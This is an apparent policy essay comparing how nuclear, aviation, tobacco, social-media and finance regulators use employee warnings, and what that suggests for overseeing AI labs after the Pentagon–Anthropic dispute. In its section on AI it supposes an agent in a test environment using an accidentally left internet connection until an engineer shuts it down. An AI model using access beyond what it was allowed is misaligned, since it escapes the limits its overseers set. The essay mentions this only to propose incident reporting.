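At the February meeting, Hegseth said that other suppliers had "never raised" Anthropic's concerns. Their silence was some evidence that the concerns were exaggerated, but only if those suppliers felt free to raise them. Fear of a penalty makes such silence weaker evidence, as a gag clause does. It also makes a lab that has seen what happened to Anthropic less likely to tell the Pentagon that its model is too unreliable for a mission.

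It isn't clear how much the designation has silenced anyone. More than 100 of Anthropic's business customers told the company they feared being associated with it. Groups representing government contractors told Lin that their members worried about similar treatment. One of them, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), later complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling had widened the meaning of supply chain risk and left contractors uncertain. CCIA had supported Anthropic in court, so it was not neutral.

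Lab employees kept talking about AI. More than 1,000 signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, and several Anthropic researchers publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon in September. The government told Lin that Anthropic "continues to speak freely". She answered that her temporary order in March had blocked the penalties, so the company's behaviour since then did not show what effect the penalties would have had.

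Most of those later statements were also about the dangers of advanced AI in general. An engineer could feel free to discuss human extinction but still avoid saying that a model makes mistakes when it picks targets. The employees who signed the court briefs were evidently willing to speak, but officials can't tell from the briefs how many colleagues were not. Nobody appears to have measured whether staff at military suppliers now say less about military uses.

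The Pentagon could ask suppliers to describe their models' weaknesses in confidence and promise not to hold the answers against them, but suppliers would probably want more than a promise before being as frank as Amodei was. He had already done much of this in a private email on January 15, which explained Anthropic's proposed limits in terms of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Six weeks later the government cut the company off.

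## Nuclear power and aviation: staff warnings as part of regulation

Nuclear and aviation regulators can't watch everything inside a power plant or an aircraft factory, so they depend on workers to report problems. Over several decades they have written rules about how companies must treat those workers. They also use a company's treatment of its staff to judge how far to believe it on other matters.

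### Millstone

In 1992 George Galatis, an engineer at Northeast Utilities, examined refuelling at Unit 1 of the company's Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut. Used fuel stays hot after a reactor shuts down, so the plant moved it into a pool of cooling water. Christianity Today's *A Cry in the Nuclear Wilderness* reports that older plants like Millstone were supposed to move only a third of the fuel, but Galatis found that Unit 1 had been moving all of it. Workers had sometimes started 65 hours after a shutdown, although the rules required them to wait 250. Galatis feared that the pool could boil and release radioactive steam. The shortcut saved about two weeks of downtime, or about $7 million at $500,000 a day for replacement power.

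This warning was easy to check, because anyone with the plant's records could compare 65 hours with 250. Time's *Nuclear Warriors* reported that Northeast hired outside consultants to prove Galatis wrong, but they agreed with him. Even an accurate report achieves little, however, if the agency that receives it has already decided to tolerate the problem. When Galatis went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), he discovered that officials there had known about the practice for a decade. The NRC said that moving all the fuel was common, and safe if a plant's cooling system could handle the heat, but Millstone's could not. Time also reported that a draft NRC inspection report had turned up in the company's files, and that Galatis accused officials of "quiet coaching".

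*Staff Actions Regarding Operation of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 1* (Taylor, 1996) informed the commissioners that Galatis and a citizens' group had petitioned the NRC in August 1995. Time put the story on its cover in March 1996. The NRC had already begun reviewing ten years of complaints from Millstone in December 1995, so the cover story did not cause everything that followed, but it probably made it much harder for the commission to settle the matter quietly. By spring the company had shut all three units to deal with various problems, and in June the NRC decided that none could restart without the commissioners' approval.

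The NRC then set two further conditions. In August 1996 it ordered an independent check of whether the plant matched its design and licence documents. A second order in October, NRC's *EA-96-439* (1996), addressed how the company treated staff who reported problems. The company's own reviews since 1991 had found that managers "tended to punish rather than reward employees who raised safety concerns", but the company had never properly acted on these findings. The NRC had been receiving an average of 42 allegations a year from Millstone, which it took as a sign that the company's internal channels did not work.

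Before restarting any unit, Northeast had to begin carrying out a plan to resolve employees' concerns and prevent retaliation. It also had to hire an outside overseer whom the NRC approved. Nobody on the overseer's team could have previously worked on the activities under review. The team could go anywhere on the site, survey employees and investigate alleged retaliation. At least every three months, it had to send its findings to the NRC and the company at the same time, so managers could not soften a report before the regulator saw it. The oversight would end only when the company's performance satisfied the NRC.

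Progress was slow. In 1997 NEAC, a Connecticut advisory council on nuclear energy, found that some employees were still uncomfortable reporting problems to management. The NRC let Unit 3 restart in 1998 and Unit 2 in 1999, but Unit 1 never restarted. The agency's inspector general also questioned how the NRC had handled complaints about Northeast's 1996 dismissal of several workers. In January 1999 the NRC's chairman ordered an independent review of those dismissals, according to the NRC's *Independent Review of Millstone Firings Ordered* (1999).

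### How the NRC handles concerns

The NRC's ban on retaliation, 10 CFR 50.7, is older than the Millstone affair. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Employee protection* (2011) forbids nuclear companies from punishing employees for telling the NRC or their employer about a possible violation, refusing to do something illegal, or testifying to Congress. The NRC can fine a company that breaks the rule, or suspend or revoke its licence. No employment agreement may discourage staff from raising such matters with the NRC, so a nuclear company could not have used exit papers like OpenAI's unless they made an exception for these reports. A company may still fire someone who has raised a concern if it has a legitimate reason.

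Under a neighbouring rule, whatever a company tells the NRC must be complete and accurate. When a company identifies something with significant implications for public safety, it must tell the agency within two working days.

In its *Policy Statement for Nuclear Employees Raising Safety Concerns Without Fear of Retaliation* (May 1996), the NRC said companies should maintain a "safety-conscious work environment", in which staff feel free to take concerns to their managers or the NRC. The statement created no new legal requirements, but the NRC said it considers how a company responded to a retaliation complaint when it decides on a penalty. It also suggested a "holding period", in which a company voluntarily keeps paying an employee who alleges retaliation until the case has been investigated.

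Commenters on a draft worried that it would discourage staff from approaching the NRC, because its advice was to normally go to their employer first or at the same time. In the final version, the NRC encourages staff to come to it whenever they think it should know something. It still expects that they will usually have told the company, reasoning that the company knows the plant best and can fix a problem fastest.

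NRC's *Backgrounder on Allegations* and a brochure from the NRC describe what happens to a report:

1. Any NRC employee who receives an allegation passes it to a coordinator, who normally writes to the person within 30 days.
2. A review board considers how serious the allegation is. It can inspect the plant, open an investigation, refer the matter to another agency, ask the company to look into it, or take no action.
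3. The NRC aims to finish simple cases within six months and tells the person what it concluded.
4. If the person alleges retaliation, the NRC may offer mediation. If the two sides settle, it usually doesn't investigate. Otherwise, its investigators interview witnesses and read the documents.

The NRC can't order a company to reinstate a dismissed employee, so the employee has to file a separate complaint with the Labor Department within 180 days. The NRC also normally won't investigate retaliation against someone who wants to stay anonymous, because it would have to ask the company about that person.

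POGO, a watchdog group, has criticised the NRC for sending allegations back to the companies. People who approach the NRC have often already tried their employer or are afraid of it, and managers have a conflict of interest when they investigate their own failures. Unlike a company, the NRC can also compel witnesses to testify. These are good reasons for the NRC itself to investigate serious accusations against management, even if the company is better placed to check a faulty valve.

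When the NRC concludes that fear is widespread at a plant, it can send the company a chilling-effect letter asking for corrective action. It sent one to the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas in August 2013, partly because allegations had been increasing since 2010, according to Power Magazine's *Safety Culture Scrutinized at U.S. Nuclear Plant*. The NRC can also write to a company after a single case. Utility Dive describes a public letter to the energy company PSEG after a jury awarded $400,000 to a security manager whom a PSEG contractor had fired for raising staffing concerns. The NRC gave PSEG 30 days to explain how it would keep the firing from silencing other workers.

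### What the number of allegations shows

The NRC received 261 allegations in 2024 and 268 in 2023, according to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report*. It substantiated 18% of the reactor allegations it closed in 2024. Some of the others were too vague to check, so an unsubstantiated allegation was not necessarily false. Still, the figure shows that a regulator can value staff warnings without expecting most of them to be right.

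The agency also uses the number of allegations to decide which sites to review more closely. In 2024, the typical operating site had three allegations from people who worked there or from anonymous sources. A site with two reactors gets a closer review if it has more than three times the typical number. Two sites passed their thresholds that year, St. Lucie in Florida with 20 allegations and Quad Cities in Illinois with 11.

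Interviews at the two plants led to opposite conclusions. At St. Lucie, an NRC team spoke to about 75 people in the operations department and found that senior managers' behaviour had made most operators unwilling to take nuclear safety concerns to their bosses. At Quad Cities, inspectors spoke to 179 people and concluded that they were comfortable raising concerns. The count was a good reason to visit both plants, but the NRC could not have used it to determine at which plant staff were afraid to raise concerns.

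The NRC sent no chilling-effect letters in 2024, even to St. Lucie. According to The Tributary, the plant's owner said that inspectors had not cited the plant for a violation because it was already correcting the problem. The article also quotes a critic of the NRC's inspection ratings who complained of "grade inflation". In April 2026 the agency extended the plant's licences by 20 years, according to Florida Power & Light's *NRC authorizes FPL's St. Lucie Nuclear Plant to operate* (2026).

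NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* shows that allegations about St. Lucie from all outside sources fell from 21 in 2024 to three in 2025. Managers could have improved, or they could have frightened people into silence. Improvement is more likely, because the NRC interviewed 29 people there in March 2025 and found no new problems.

The system also depends on the NRC's own staff being willing to speak up. *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) argues from an internal study that many were not. According to *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (Nuclear News, 2026), the agency has since been changing how it handles staff disagreement, as part of an overhaul that President Trump ordered in 2025 to speed up nuclear construction. If inspectors become more reluctant to object, a plant worker could report a problem properly and still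 find, as Galatis did, that the agency doesn't act.

### Boeing employees who work for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies on company staff even more directly, by letting some of them do its work. The FAA's expert panel report, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, says that more than 1,000 Boeing employees approve designs, witness tests and inspect parts on the FAA's behalf. They must do this work independently of Boeing, although Boeing still employs them.

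This arrangement, known as delegation, lets the FAA use engineers who know the aircraft well without hiring them all. But the FAA can rely on these engineers only if they can reject a design without harming their careers.

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people and badly damaged the FAA's trust in the company. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused a flight-control system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. In October 2019 Boeing disclosed instant messages from 2016 in which Mark Forkner, then its chief technical pilot for the 737, told a colleague that MCAS was "running rampant" in a simulator. He also said he might have unknowingly misled the FAA, according to Fortune (2019). In emails to an FAA official, he had described "Jedi-mind tricking" foreign regulators into accepting the pilot training Boeing proposed.

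BloombergQuint's *Internal Boeing Messages Say 737 Max ‘Designed by Clowns’* reports that Boeing had given these messages to federal investigators early in 2019 but not to the FAA. The FAA said it was "disappointed" that Boeing had not shared them as soon as it found them.

In January 2020 Boeing released more than 100 further pages of employees' messages. One employee had written that the plane was "designed by clowns". Another, writing about dealings with the FAA, said that God had not forgiven him for "the covering up I did last year" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2020). The messages also showed that Boeing had cared so much about pilot training because it wanted regulators to treat the MAX as very similar to the previous 737, so that airlines would have to pay for only minimal training. Gates and Kamb report in *Boeing worker on Max* that employees had successfully resisted demands for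 more training over several years.

Like Amodei's leaked memo, these messages to colleagues are better evidence of what their writers thought than of anything else, including the state of the aircraft. Forkner's lawyer blamed the simulator's software for what Forkner had seen, and a jury acquitted Forkner of fraud in 2022. The insult about clowns could have been ordinary grumbling, but the remark about covering up was more serious because it suggested that somebody had kept information from the FAA. Boeing called the messages "completely unacceptable" (Kaji, 2020, *'Incredibly damning' Boeing documents reveal 737 Max concerns*).

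The delay also made people doubt Boeing's later disclosures. KING 5 reported that Peter DeFazio, who led the House investigation, said his committee would question whether it had received every document it should have. If Boeing had sent Forkner's messages to the FAA when it found them, they would still have been embarrassing, but sending them would have been some evidence that Boeing reported bad news about itself.

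### What the FAA and Congress changed

In November 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the airworthiness certificate that each new 737 MAX needs before an airline can fly it. In 2022 it did the same for the 787. It didn't let Boeing issue any of these certificates again until September 2025, and then only in alternating weeks. The FAA left most of the other delegated work with Boeing throughout, perhaps because it didn't have enough engineers to take over.

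Congress tried to make delegated staff more independent with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The law makes it illegal for supervisors at makers of large airliners to interfere with these employees' work for the FAA, and lets the agency fine them if they do. Interference includes harassment and threats. It also includes assigning duties that conflict with the delegated work, which may be a more common way to apply pressure. The FAA must also approve the people a company chooses for these jobs.

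The same law set up the expert panel, which spent a year reading more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and conducting more than 250 interviews. In February 2024 it reported a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees over safety. Boeing had reorganised the management of its delegated staff, which gave managers fewer opportunities to retaliate, but they could still do so through pay and the rankings used to decide whom to furlough without pay.

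Boeing had made many of the changes a regulator might want, including a confidential reporting website, an ombudsperson for delegated staff and a safety committee on its board. Even so, some people the panel interviewed doubted that the reporting systems would protect them. The panel also learned that a manager who decided an employee's pay might investigate that employee's report. In September 2024 the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them for Boeing alone, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

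On April 17, 2024, two Senate committees held hearings on Boeing. Sam Salehpour, a quality engineer at the company, testified at one that it had taken shortcuts when joining sections of the 787's fuselage. He said his managers had responded to his complaints by threatening him and moving him to another programme. Boeing defended the aircraft's safety and said it did not tolerate retaliation. At the other hearing, members of the expert panel presented their findings to the Senate Commerce Committee, whose chair wanted safety management rules "with teeth". The panel had not investigated particular aircraft, so its findings couldn't confirm what Salehpour said about the 787. But they made his account of retaliation more plausible, because many employees at several sites had independently described a company where retaliation could happen.

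### Immunity for reporting a mistake

Pilots and air traffic controllers can report problems to NASA through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. A crash near Washington in December 1974 led to the system's creation. A TWA crew misunderstood their instructions for approaching the airport and flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

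The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess errors to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA took over the following year. It has no power to punish pilots, and it removes names from the reports before sharing what it learns.

People who report also get limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it will generally not fine the pilot or suspend their licence, as long as the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. The violation must have been unintentional, and the protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or people with another violation in the previous five years.

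Pilots who report their own mistakes get immunity because they are often the only ones who know about them. Without it, reporting a mistake would expose them to punishment they could avoid by staying silent. The limits on immunity matter because a pilot who could escape any penalty by filling in a form would have less reason to be careful. The reports can't show how common a mistake is, since pilots choose whether to send them, but even one report can reveal that an instruction is confusing.

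Boeing's factory workers in Washington state have a similar programme, run jointly by the company, the machinists' union and the FAA. The expert panel recommended extending it to all of Boeing's sites.

### How a warning can help the company

Staff warnings need not lower a regulator's opinion of a company. Suppose two plants each have 20 faults, and workers report 16 at the first and four at the second. The second plant appears safer from its reports, but it has 16 unreported faults, compared with four at the first. A regulator who understood this would be more worried about the second plant.

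A regulator's trust in a company also depends on whom workers tell about problems. If they tell their managers and the managers fix the problems, the regulator has reason to believe the company when it says a plant is safe. Workers who go straight to the regulator may have given up on their managers, as many at Millstone apparently had. Companies can also report themselves. In 2024, the companies the NRC regulates raised 48% of the concerns about deliberate or reckless rule-breaking in its allegation programme.

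Regulators can't judge this from a company's policies alone. The expert panel found that Boeing's safety management procedures followed international standards, but that the average employee didn't understand their part in them. Boeing counted how many people had completed its safety training but didn't measure what they had learned. The panel discovered the lack of understanding by interviewing employees. Even interviews are imperfect, since some employees said that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand.

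### What could work for AI

American regulators have much less power over AI labs than over nuclear plants. Millstone couldn't sell electricity until the NRC was satisfied, whereas a lab needs no federal licence to train or release a model. The European Commission's power to restrict a model's sale is closer to the NRC's, but it may not cover models that a lab uses only internally.

There are also few agreed standards for AI labs. A researcher who thinks a safety test was too short usually has no equivalent of the 250-hour rule to cite. California's SB 53 helps somewhat by requiring large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. But each lab writes its own framework, so a more careful lab may set more rules that its staff could report it for breaking.

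The NRC bases inspectors at nuclear plants, while CAISI, the federal office that tests AI models, has no comparable presence inside the labs. Many warnings from lab employees are also forecasts, which a review board can't check the way it could check the temperature of a fuel pool.

The NRC compares each plant with more than 50 others, but there are too few frontier labs to say what a normal number of allegations would be. The NRC also withholds allegation figures for most of its smaller licensees because the employer might work out who had complained, and figures for a safety team of 20 people would carry the same risk.

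Some of the methods would still work, because they don't require anyone to settle a technical question. An agency could ask a lab's safety staff whether they would take a serious concern to their managers, as the NRC asked the operators at St. Lucie. If most said no, officials would have good reason to doubt the lab's assurances, whatever their own views on the risk of extinction. The agency would need to choose the interviewees itself and speak to them without the company's lawyers present.

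An agency could also send a lab a letter like the one PSEG received. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026 in a dispute over sharing information, officials could have publicly asked the company how it would reassure their remaining colleagues, without deciding who was right. In such cases, a lab could offer a holding period, paying the researchers until someone independent has reviewed the evidence.

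The aviation reporting system might transfer best to AI. CAISI's lack of enforcement powers makes it harder to get a lab to fix something, but it could help CAISI collect reports, as it does for NASA. Suppose an engineer accidentally leaves a test environment connected to the internet, notices an agent using the connection, and shuts it down before any harm occurs. The engineer may be the only person who knows. If the labs agreed not to punish unintentional mistakes that staff reported within ten days, CAISI could warn every lab about the weakness without naming the engineer or the company.

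Labs might accept such a system more readily than a licence, because it would help them avoid one another's mistakes. They would still have to trust the government not to use the reports against them. Anthropic's experience with the Pentagon gives them a reason to want that protection in law.

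## Tobacco, social media and finance: insider evidence against company claims

A nuclear plant can lose its licence for hiding a safety problem, but American cigarette makers faced no comparable regulator, and for decades they denied that their product was addictive. In the 1990s, evidence from inside the companies helped end the denials. Employees have since contradicted social media companies and firms accused of financial fraud, with quite different results.

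### Seven executives under oath

On April 14, 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies all testified under oath to a House subcommittee that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. William Campbell of Philip Morris also said that his company did not "manipulate nor independently control" the nicotine in its cigarettes. FRONTLINE's *Nicotine and Tobacco* reproduces much of the hearing.

Campbell's statement about manipulation was a claim about what happened in his factories, so someone with access to them could check it. The statements about addiction were harder to disprove, because an executive who says "I believe" can be wrong without lying. The meaning of "addiction" was also open to argument. Campbell pointed out that nobody gets drunk on cigarettes and that 90% of the 40 million Americans who had quit had done so without help.

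The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) opened a formal investigation of the industry in February 1994. David Kessler, who ran the agency at the time, described it in *United States' Written Direct Examination of Dr. David A. Kessler* (2004). The FDA could test some of the companies' claims without insiders. Alexander Spears of Lorillard told Congress that nicotine levels had always fallen along with tar, but government figures showed that since 1982 nicotine had risen while tar had not.

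Campbell replied that filters remove tar more efficiently than nicotine, which is a reasonable explanation for measurements of smoke. But the FDA's laboratory had also measured the nicotine concentration in the tobacco itself, which a filter can't change. It found 1.46% in the regular version of Philip Morris's Merit cigarettes, 1.67% in the light version and 1.99% in the lightest.

When FDA officials visited Philip Morris's plant in Virginia, company representatives told them that the ratio of tar to nicotine was always 15 to 1. That evening, the officials worked out that one of the lighter brands had a ratio closer to 10 to 1. They asked for the formulas the next day, and the company conceded that the ratio could vary. The industry later confirmed that it controlled nicotine levels largely by blending different tobacco leaves.

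The FDA could not learn from these tests why the companies did this. It needed evidence of what they knew and wanted, because under American law a product counts as a drug if its maker "intended" it to affect the body. Subcommittee members pressed the executives for their internal research, and according to the Los Angeles Times (1994) the executives reluctantly agreed to hand it over. When James Johnston of R.J. Reynolds tried to hold back trade secrets, the chairman threatened him with a subpoena.

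### The leaked papers

Four weeks after the hearing, Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, received a box of documents at his office from a sender who called himself "Mr Butts". Cummings and Pollay explain that a paralegal had copied the papers while working for a law firm that represented Brown & Williamson, one of the seven companies.

The most famous is a July 1963 memo by Addison Yeaman, the company's general counsel. "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive, drug," he wrote, according to FRONTLINE's *Addison Yeaman Memo*. FRONTLINE also reads the memo as an admission that cigarettes cause lung cancer, but that is less clear, because Yeaman introduces his list of diseases as what he assumes the surgeon general's committee will say. He does not qualify the sentence about addiction in this way.

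The memo alone couldn't prove what the company's leaders believed 31 years later, or even that they agreed with Yeaman in 1963. He wanted the industry to pay for serious cancer research and put a warning on its packets, but the industry did neither at the time. However, *Nicotine and addiction. The Brown and Williamson documents* (1995), a study in the medical journal JAMA, found that from 1962 to 1984, employees of the company and its British parent consistently treated nicotine as the reason people smoke. It also found little sign that the companies had studied nicotine's taste or flavour, which they publicly gave as the reason it was in cigarettes.

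In 1992, closer to the time of the executives' testimony, Brown & Williamson's parent considered buying a maker of nicotine patches. According to FDA's *Nicotine in Cigarettes and Smokeless Tobacco Is a Drug* (1996), the company's lawyers objected that selling patches "undercuts our position on addiction" and would suggest that the company was in "the nicotine delivery business". The lawyers were worried about appearances and did not say that nicotine was addictive, but their memo would have shown an official that the company's denial was a legal position it was trying to protect.

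### Jeffrey Wigand

Jeffrey Wigand ran research and development at Brown & Williamson from 1989 until the company fired him in 1993. He began talking to the FDA in confidence, and David Kessler, the FDA commissioner, remembered him as exceptionally anxious. Kessler knew some of the other informants only by code names.

Wigand told the FDA to look for patents on tobacco bred to contain extra nicotine. In May 1994 the agency asked Brown & Williamson whether it had bred such tobacco, and its representatives said it had not. An FDA librarian then found a Brazilian patent, held by Brown & Williamson, for a tobacco plant called Y-1. Its leaves were about 6% nicotine, well above the level in other varieties.

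The FDA also learned that the company had grown Y-1 in Brazil and shipped it to the United States. When officials confronted the company with this evidence in June, it admitted breeding the plant. The company had at least 3.5 million pounds of Y-1 in stock and had used it in about five varieties of cigarettes sold to Americans.

This is probably the clearest case in the affair of an employee changing what officials believed about a fact. But the officials didn't have to take Wigand's word for it. Kessler testified that he considered no informant reliable until he could corroborate what they told him. Wigand mainly helped by telling the agency where to look, and he could also explain what it found. Brown & Williamson had a 1991 handbook for its leaf blenders called "Root Technology", and Kessler thought it was Wigand who explained that the name was code for the use of ammonia, which makes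 nicotine act faster.

Corroboration became more important once the company attacked Wigand's character. In November 1995 he gave sworn evidence in Mississippi's lawsuit against the industry, and in January the Wall Street Journal published a leaked copy. Wigand said that Thomas Sandefur, the company's former chief executive and one of the seven who had testified, had often said they were in the nicotine delivery business. A lawyer for the company called Wigand's life "a pattern of lies" and said he had faced accusations of shoplifting and spousal abuse, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Chief Lied, Scientist Says*. Wigand's lawyer said the accusers had withdrawn those claims.

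The company's lawyers had not yet cross-examined Wigand, so an official who believed the worst about him would have had reason to doubt his account of Sandefur's remarks, but not the patent. The 1992 memo made his account more plausible, because the company's own lawyers had used almost the same phrase.

Wigand's confidentiality agreement delayed his evidence even after he had decided to speak. CBS interviewed him in August 1995 but held the interview back because it feared a multibillion-dollar lawsuit for interfering with the agreement, according to a transcript in the Congressional Record (1996). The network broadcast the interview only after the Journal had published his deposition.

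People who followed the case disagree about how much Wigand mattered. PBS's *Former Vice President, Brown & Williamson Tobacco* calls his deposition the most important evidence to emerge from within the industry. The FDA called his testimony "not essential to any of the Agency's determinations". When it wrote this in August 1996, the agency had three decades of company papers. In early 1994 it had far fewer, so a good tip was much more useful.

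### What the tobacco evidence changed

In August 1996 the FDA declared that cigarettes were drug-delivery devices and that it could regulate them. It gave three reasons for concluding that the companies intended nicotine's effects: any reasonable manufacturer would have foreseen the effects, most smokers smoked to get them, and the companies' own research and statements showed that the companies knew about them. The agency considered each reason sufficient on its own.

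The FDA relied on a scientific consensus that had formed since 1980, not on the leaked papers, to conclude that nicotine was addictive. It said that this consensus made the industry's denial "simply not credible". The papers made it very hard to believe that the companies had honestly disagreed with the scientists. An official who concludes that the companies were dishonest has a reason to distrust their later claims too, including ones that nobody has leaked anything about.

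When the federal government sued the tobacco industry in 1999, a Philip Morris lawyer said it was "absurd" for the government to claim ignorance of the risks after decades of warning the public about smoking. This was a fair point about the danger of cigarettes, but a much weaker one about addiction. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Cigarette Makers Denounce Suit as Official Hypocrisy* (1999), the government's complaint accused Brown & Williamson of deciding in 1963 to keep what it knew about nicotine from the surgeon general, whose report the following year did not conclude that nicotine was addictive.

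Strong evidence did not give the FDA the legal power to regulate tobacco. In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not meant the agency to have that power, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson*. Congress granted it only in 2009, 15 years after Glantz received the box of leaked company documents.

State attorneys general could already sue, and they got results sooner. In 1998, 52 states and territories settled with the four largest tobacco companies, according to NAAG's *The Master Settlement Agreement*. The companies agreed to restrict their marketing, pay more than $200 billion over 25 years and publish the documents they had produced in the lawsuits (Tobacco Control Laws' *Master Settlement Agreement*). Those documents gave officials and researchers far more evidence than the original leak had.

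That January, several tobacco chief executives had admitted under oath that nicotine was addictive or that smoking caused disease, according to Nautilus' *The First Time Tobacco Executives Admitted Smoking Is Bad for You* (2026). By then the companies wanted Congress to approve a national settlement, and continued denial would have made approval harder to get.

The sworn denials led to no perjury charges. *Tobacco Under Oath* (1998), a report by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, compared the executives' 1994 answers with the companies' documents and called the executives "at best, disingenuous and, at worst, lying". To convict them of perjury, prosecutors would have had to prove that they lied. The Justice Department dropped its five-year criminal investigation in 1999 after winning one conviction, of a small California company for a misdemeanour.

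On the same day, the Department of Justice filed a civil racketeering suit against the cigarette companies. Its announcement, *United States Sues Cigarette Companies to Recover Federal Health Care Costs* (1999), says the allegations were based on recently revealed internal documents. A civil case requires less proof than a criminal one. This one also concerned what the companies had told the public over decades, so it didn't depend on seven carefully worded answers. California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies* quotes a federal judge's 2006 finding that the companies had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public" for 50 years. Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA* reports that an appeals court upheld most of the ruling in 2009.

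The tobacco case supports the idea that documents can destroy a company's factual credibility in a way that opinions don't. The surgeon general had called nicotine addictive in 1988, and six years later the companies were still denying it to Congress. But other factors added to the documents' effect. The science was already settled, the FDA had begun investigating before the leak, and the states had a financial reason to sue because they had paid for smokers' medical care.

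### Frances Haugen and Facebook

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook (now Meta), gave tens of thousands of pages of internal documents to the SEC, Congress and the Wall Street Journal. The Journal began publishing stories based on them in September, and Haugen testified before a Senate subcommittee on October 5.

One slide about Instagram, Facebook's photo-sharing app, read: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The company replied that this figure covered only girls who already had such issues. It added that for 11 of the 12 problems surveyed, including loneliness and anxiety, girls who struggled with the problem were more likely to say Instagram helped than that it made things worse. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, accused critics of using leaked documents selectively "to paint a false picture of our company".

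Facebook's reply was partly fair. Teenagers' opinions about how Instagram affects them don't prove what its effects are, and the leaked documents may have been selective. But Facebook could have addressed the selectivity by publishing the rest of the research, and it released only two of the slide decks, with its own notes.

As with tobacco, officials learned more from the leaked documents about the company's candour than about the scientific question. In August 2021 two senators had asked Facebook what its research showed about young people's mental health, and its answer did not mention these findings. Even if Instagram did more good than harm, the senators had asked for relevant evidence and hadn't received it. The parallel with tobacco is imperfect because Facebook had not flatly denied under oath that its products could hurt anyone, and scientists had reached no consensus like the one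 on nicotine.

Haugen also gave evidence that autumn to legislators in London and Brussels, who were already working on laws that would make large platforms assess the risks of their products and give regulators information about them. The EU adopted its Digital Services Act in October 2022, and Britain passed its Online Safety Act a year later. Haugen's documents gave supporters of these laws examples of what platforms knew and had not disclosed, but the European Commission had proposed its law in 2020, and the British government had published a draft before she went public.

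Congress held many hearings but passed little legislation. Two senators introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022, and the Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. Some opponents feared that it would lead platforms to censor lawful speech. State attorneys general acted sooner, as they had with tobacco, and in October 2023 dozens of them sued Meta over harm to young users.

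### Later witnesses from Meta

Former Meta employees testified at two Senate hearings in 2025. In April, Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, said the company had worked with Chinese officials on censorship tools. Meta called her testimony "divorced from reality". A month earlier, an arbitrator had temporarily barred her from promoting her memoir because she had signed a non-disparagement clause. The order did not stop her from answering senators' questions, so Congress heard criticism that she could not freely repeat on a book tour.

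In September Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, who had researched the safety of Meta's virtual reality products, testified that the company had suppressed evidence of harm to children. Sattizahn said a boy in Germany told researchers in an interview that strangers had sexually propositioned his younger brother. He said a manager ordered the researchers to delete the recording. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, since 2022. The number of studies doesn't settle the dispute, because a company can approve many studies and still steer them away from unfavorable findings.

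The two researchers said that Meta's lawyers had become more involved in sensitive research after Haugen's disclosures. If so, a large leak may lead staff to write less down, which would make the next leak less informative. Wigand had similarly said that a lawyer at Brown & Williamson deleted 12 pages from the minutes of a meeting about safer cigarettes. Officials who want documents may therefore need rules that require companies to keep them.

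Senators at the September hearing called again for the Kids Online Safety Act, which its sponsors had reintroduced in May. The bill had not become law by the end of 2025.

### What studies of fraud have found

Researchers have studied whistleblowers most thoroughly in finance, where court cases and enforcement records provide data. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) traces who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. It credits employees with exposing about 17%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

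Financial rewards seemed to make employees more likely to expose fraud. In health care, where people who report fraud against the government can receive a share of what it recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said that they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed as a result of speaking out.

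The study could include only frauds that somebody had exposed. The same economists later used the 2002 collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how many frauds stay hidden. Andersen's clients all had to find new auditors and came under unusual scrutiny, so investigators probably found a larger share of their frauds than of other companies' frauds. The comparison suggested that only about a third of frauds normally come to light. At that rate, there would be another 200 hidden frauds for every 100 known ones, and the 17 that employees exposed would be fewer than 6% of the total.

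In *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, Call, Martin and colleagues (2018) combined government records of employees' allegations with American enforcement cases from 1978 to 2012 to study whether whistleblowers make a difference once regulators act. When a whistleblower was involved, companies paid about $93 million more in penalties, executives received prison sentences about 27 months longer, and regulators began proceedings sooner.

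The researchers adjusted for differences between the cases, but whistleblowers may still be more likely to come forward about the worst frauds, which would attract larger penalties anyway. The study also can't show what happened to employees whose reports regulators ignored. It provides good evidence that enforcement is tougher in cases involving whistleblowers, but weaker evidence that whistleblowers are the reason.

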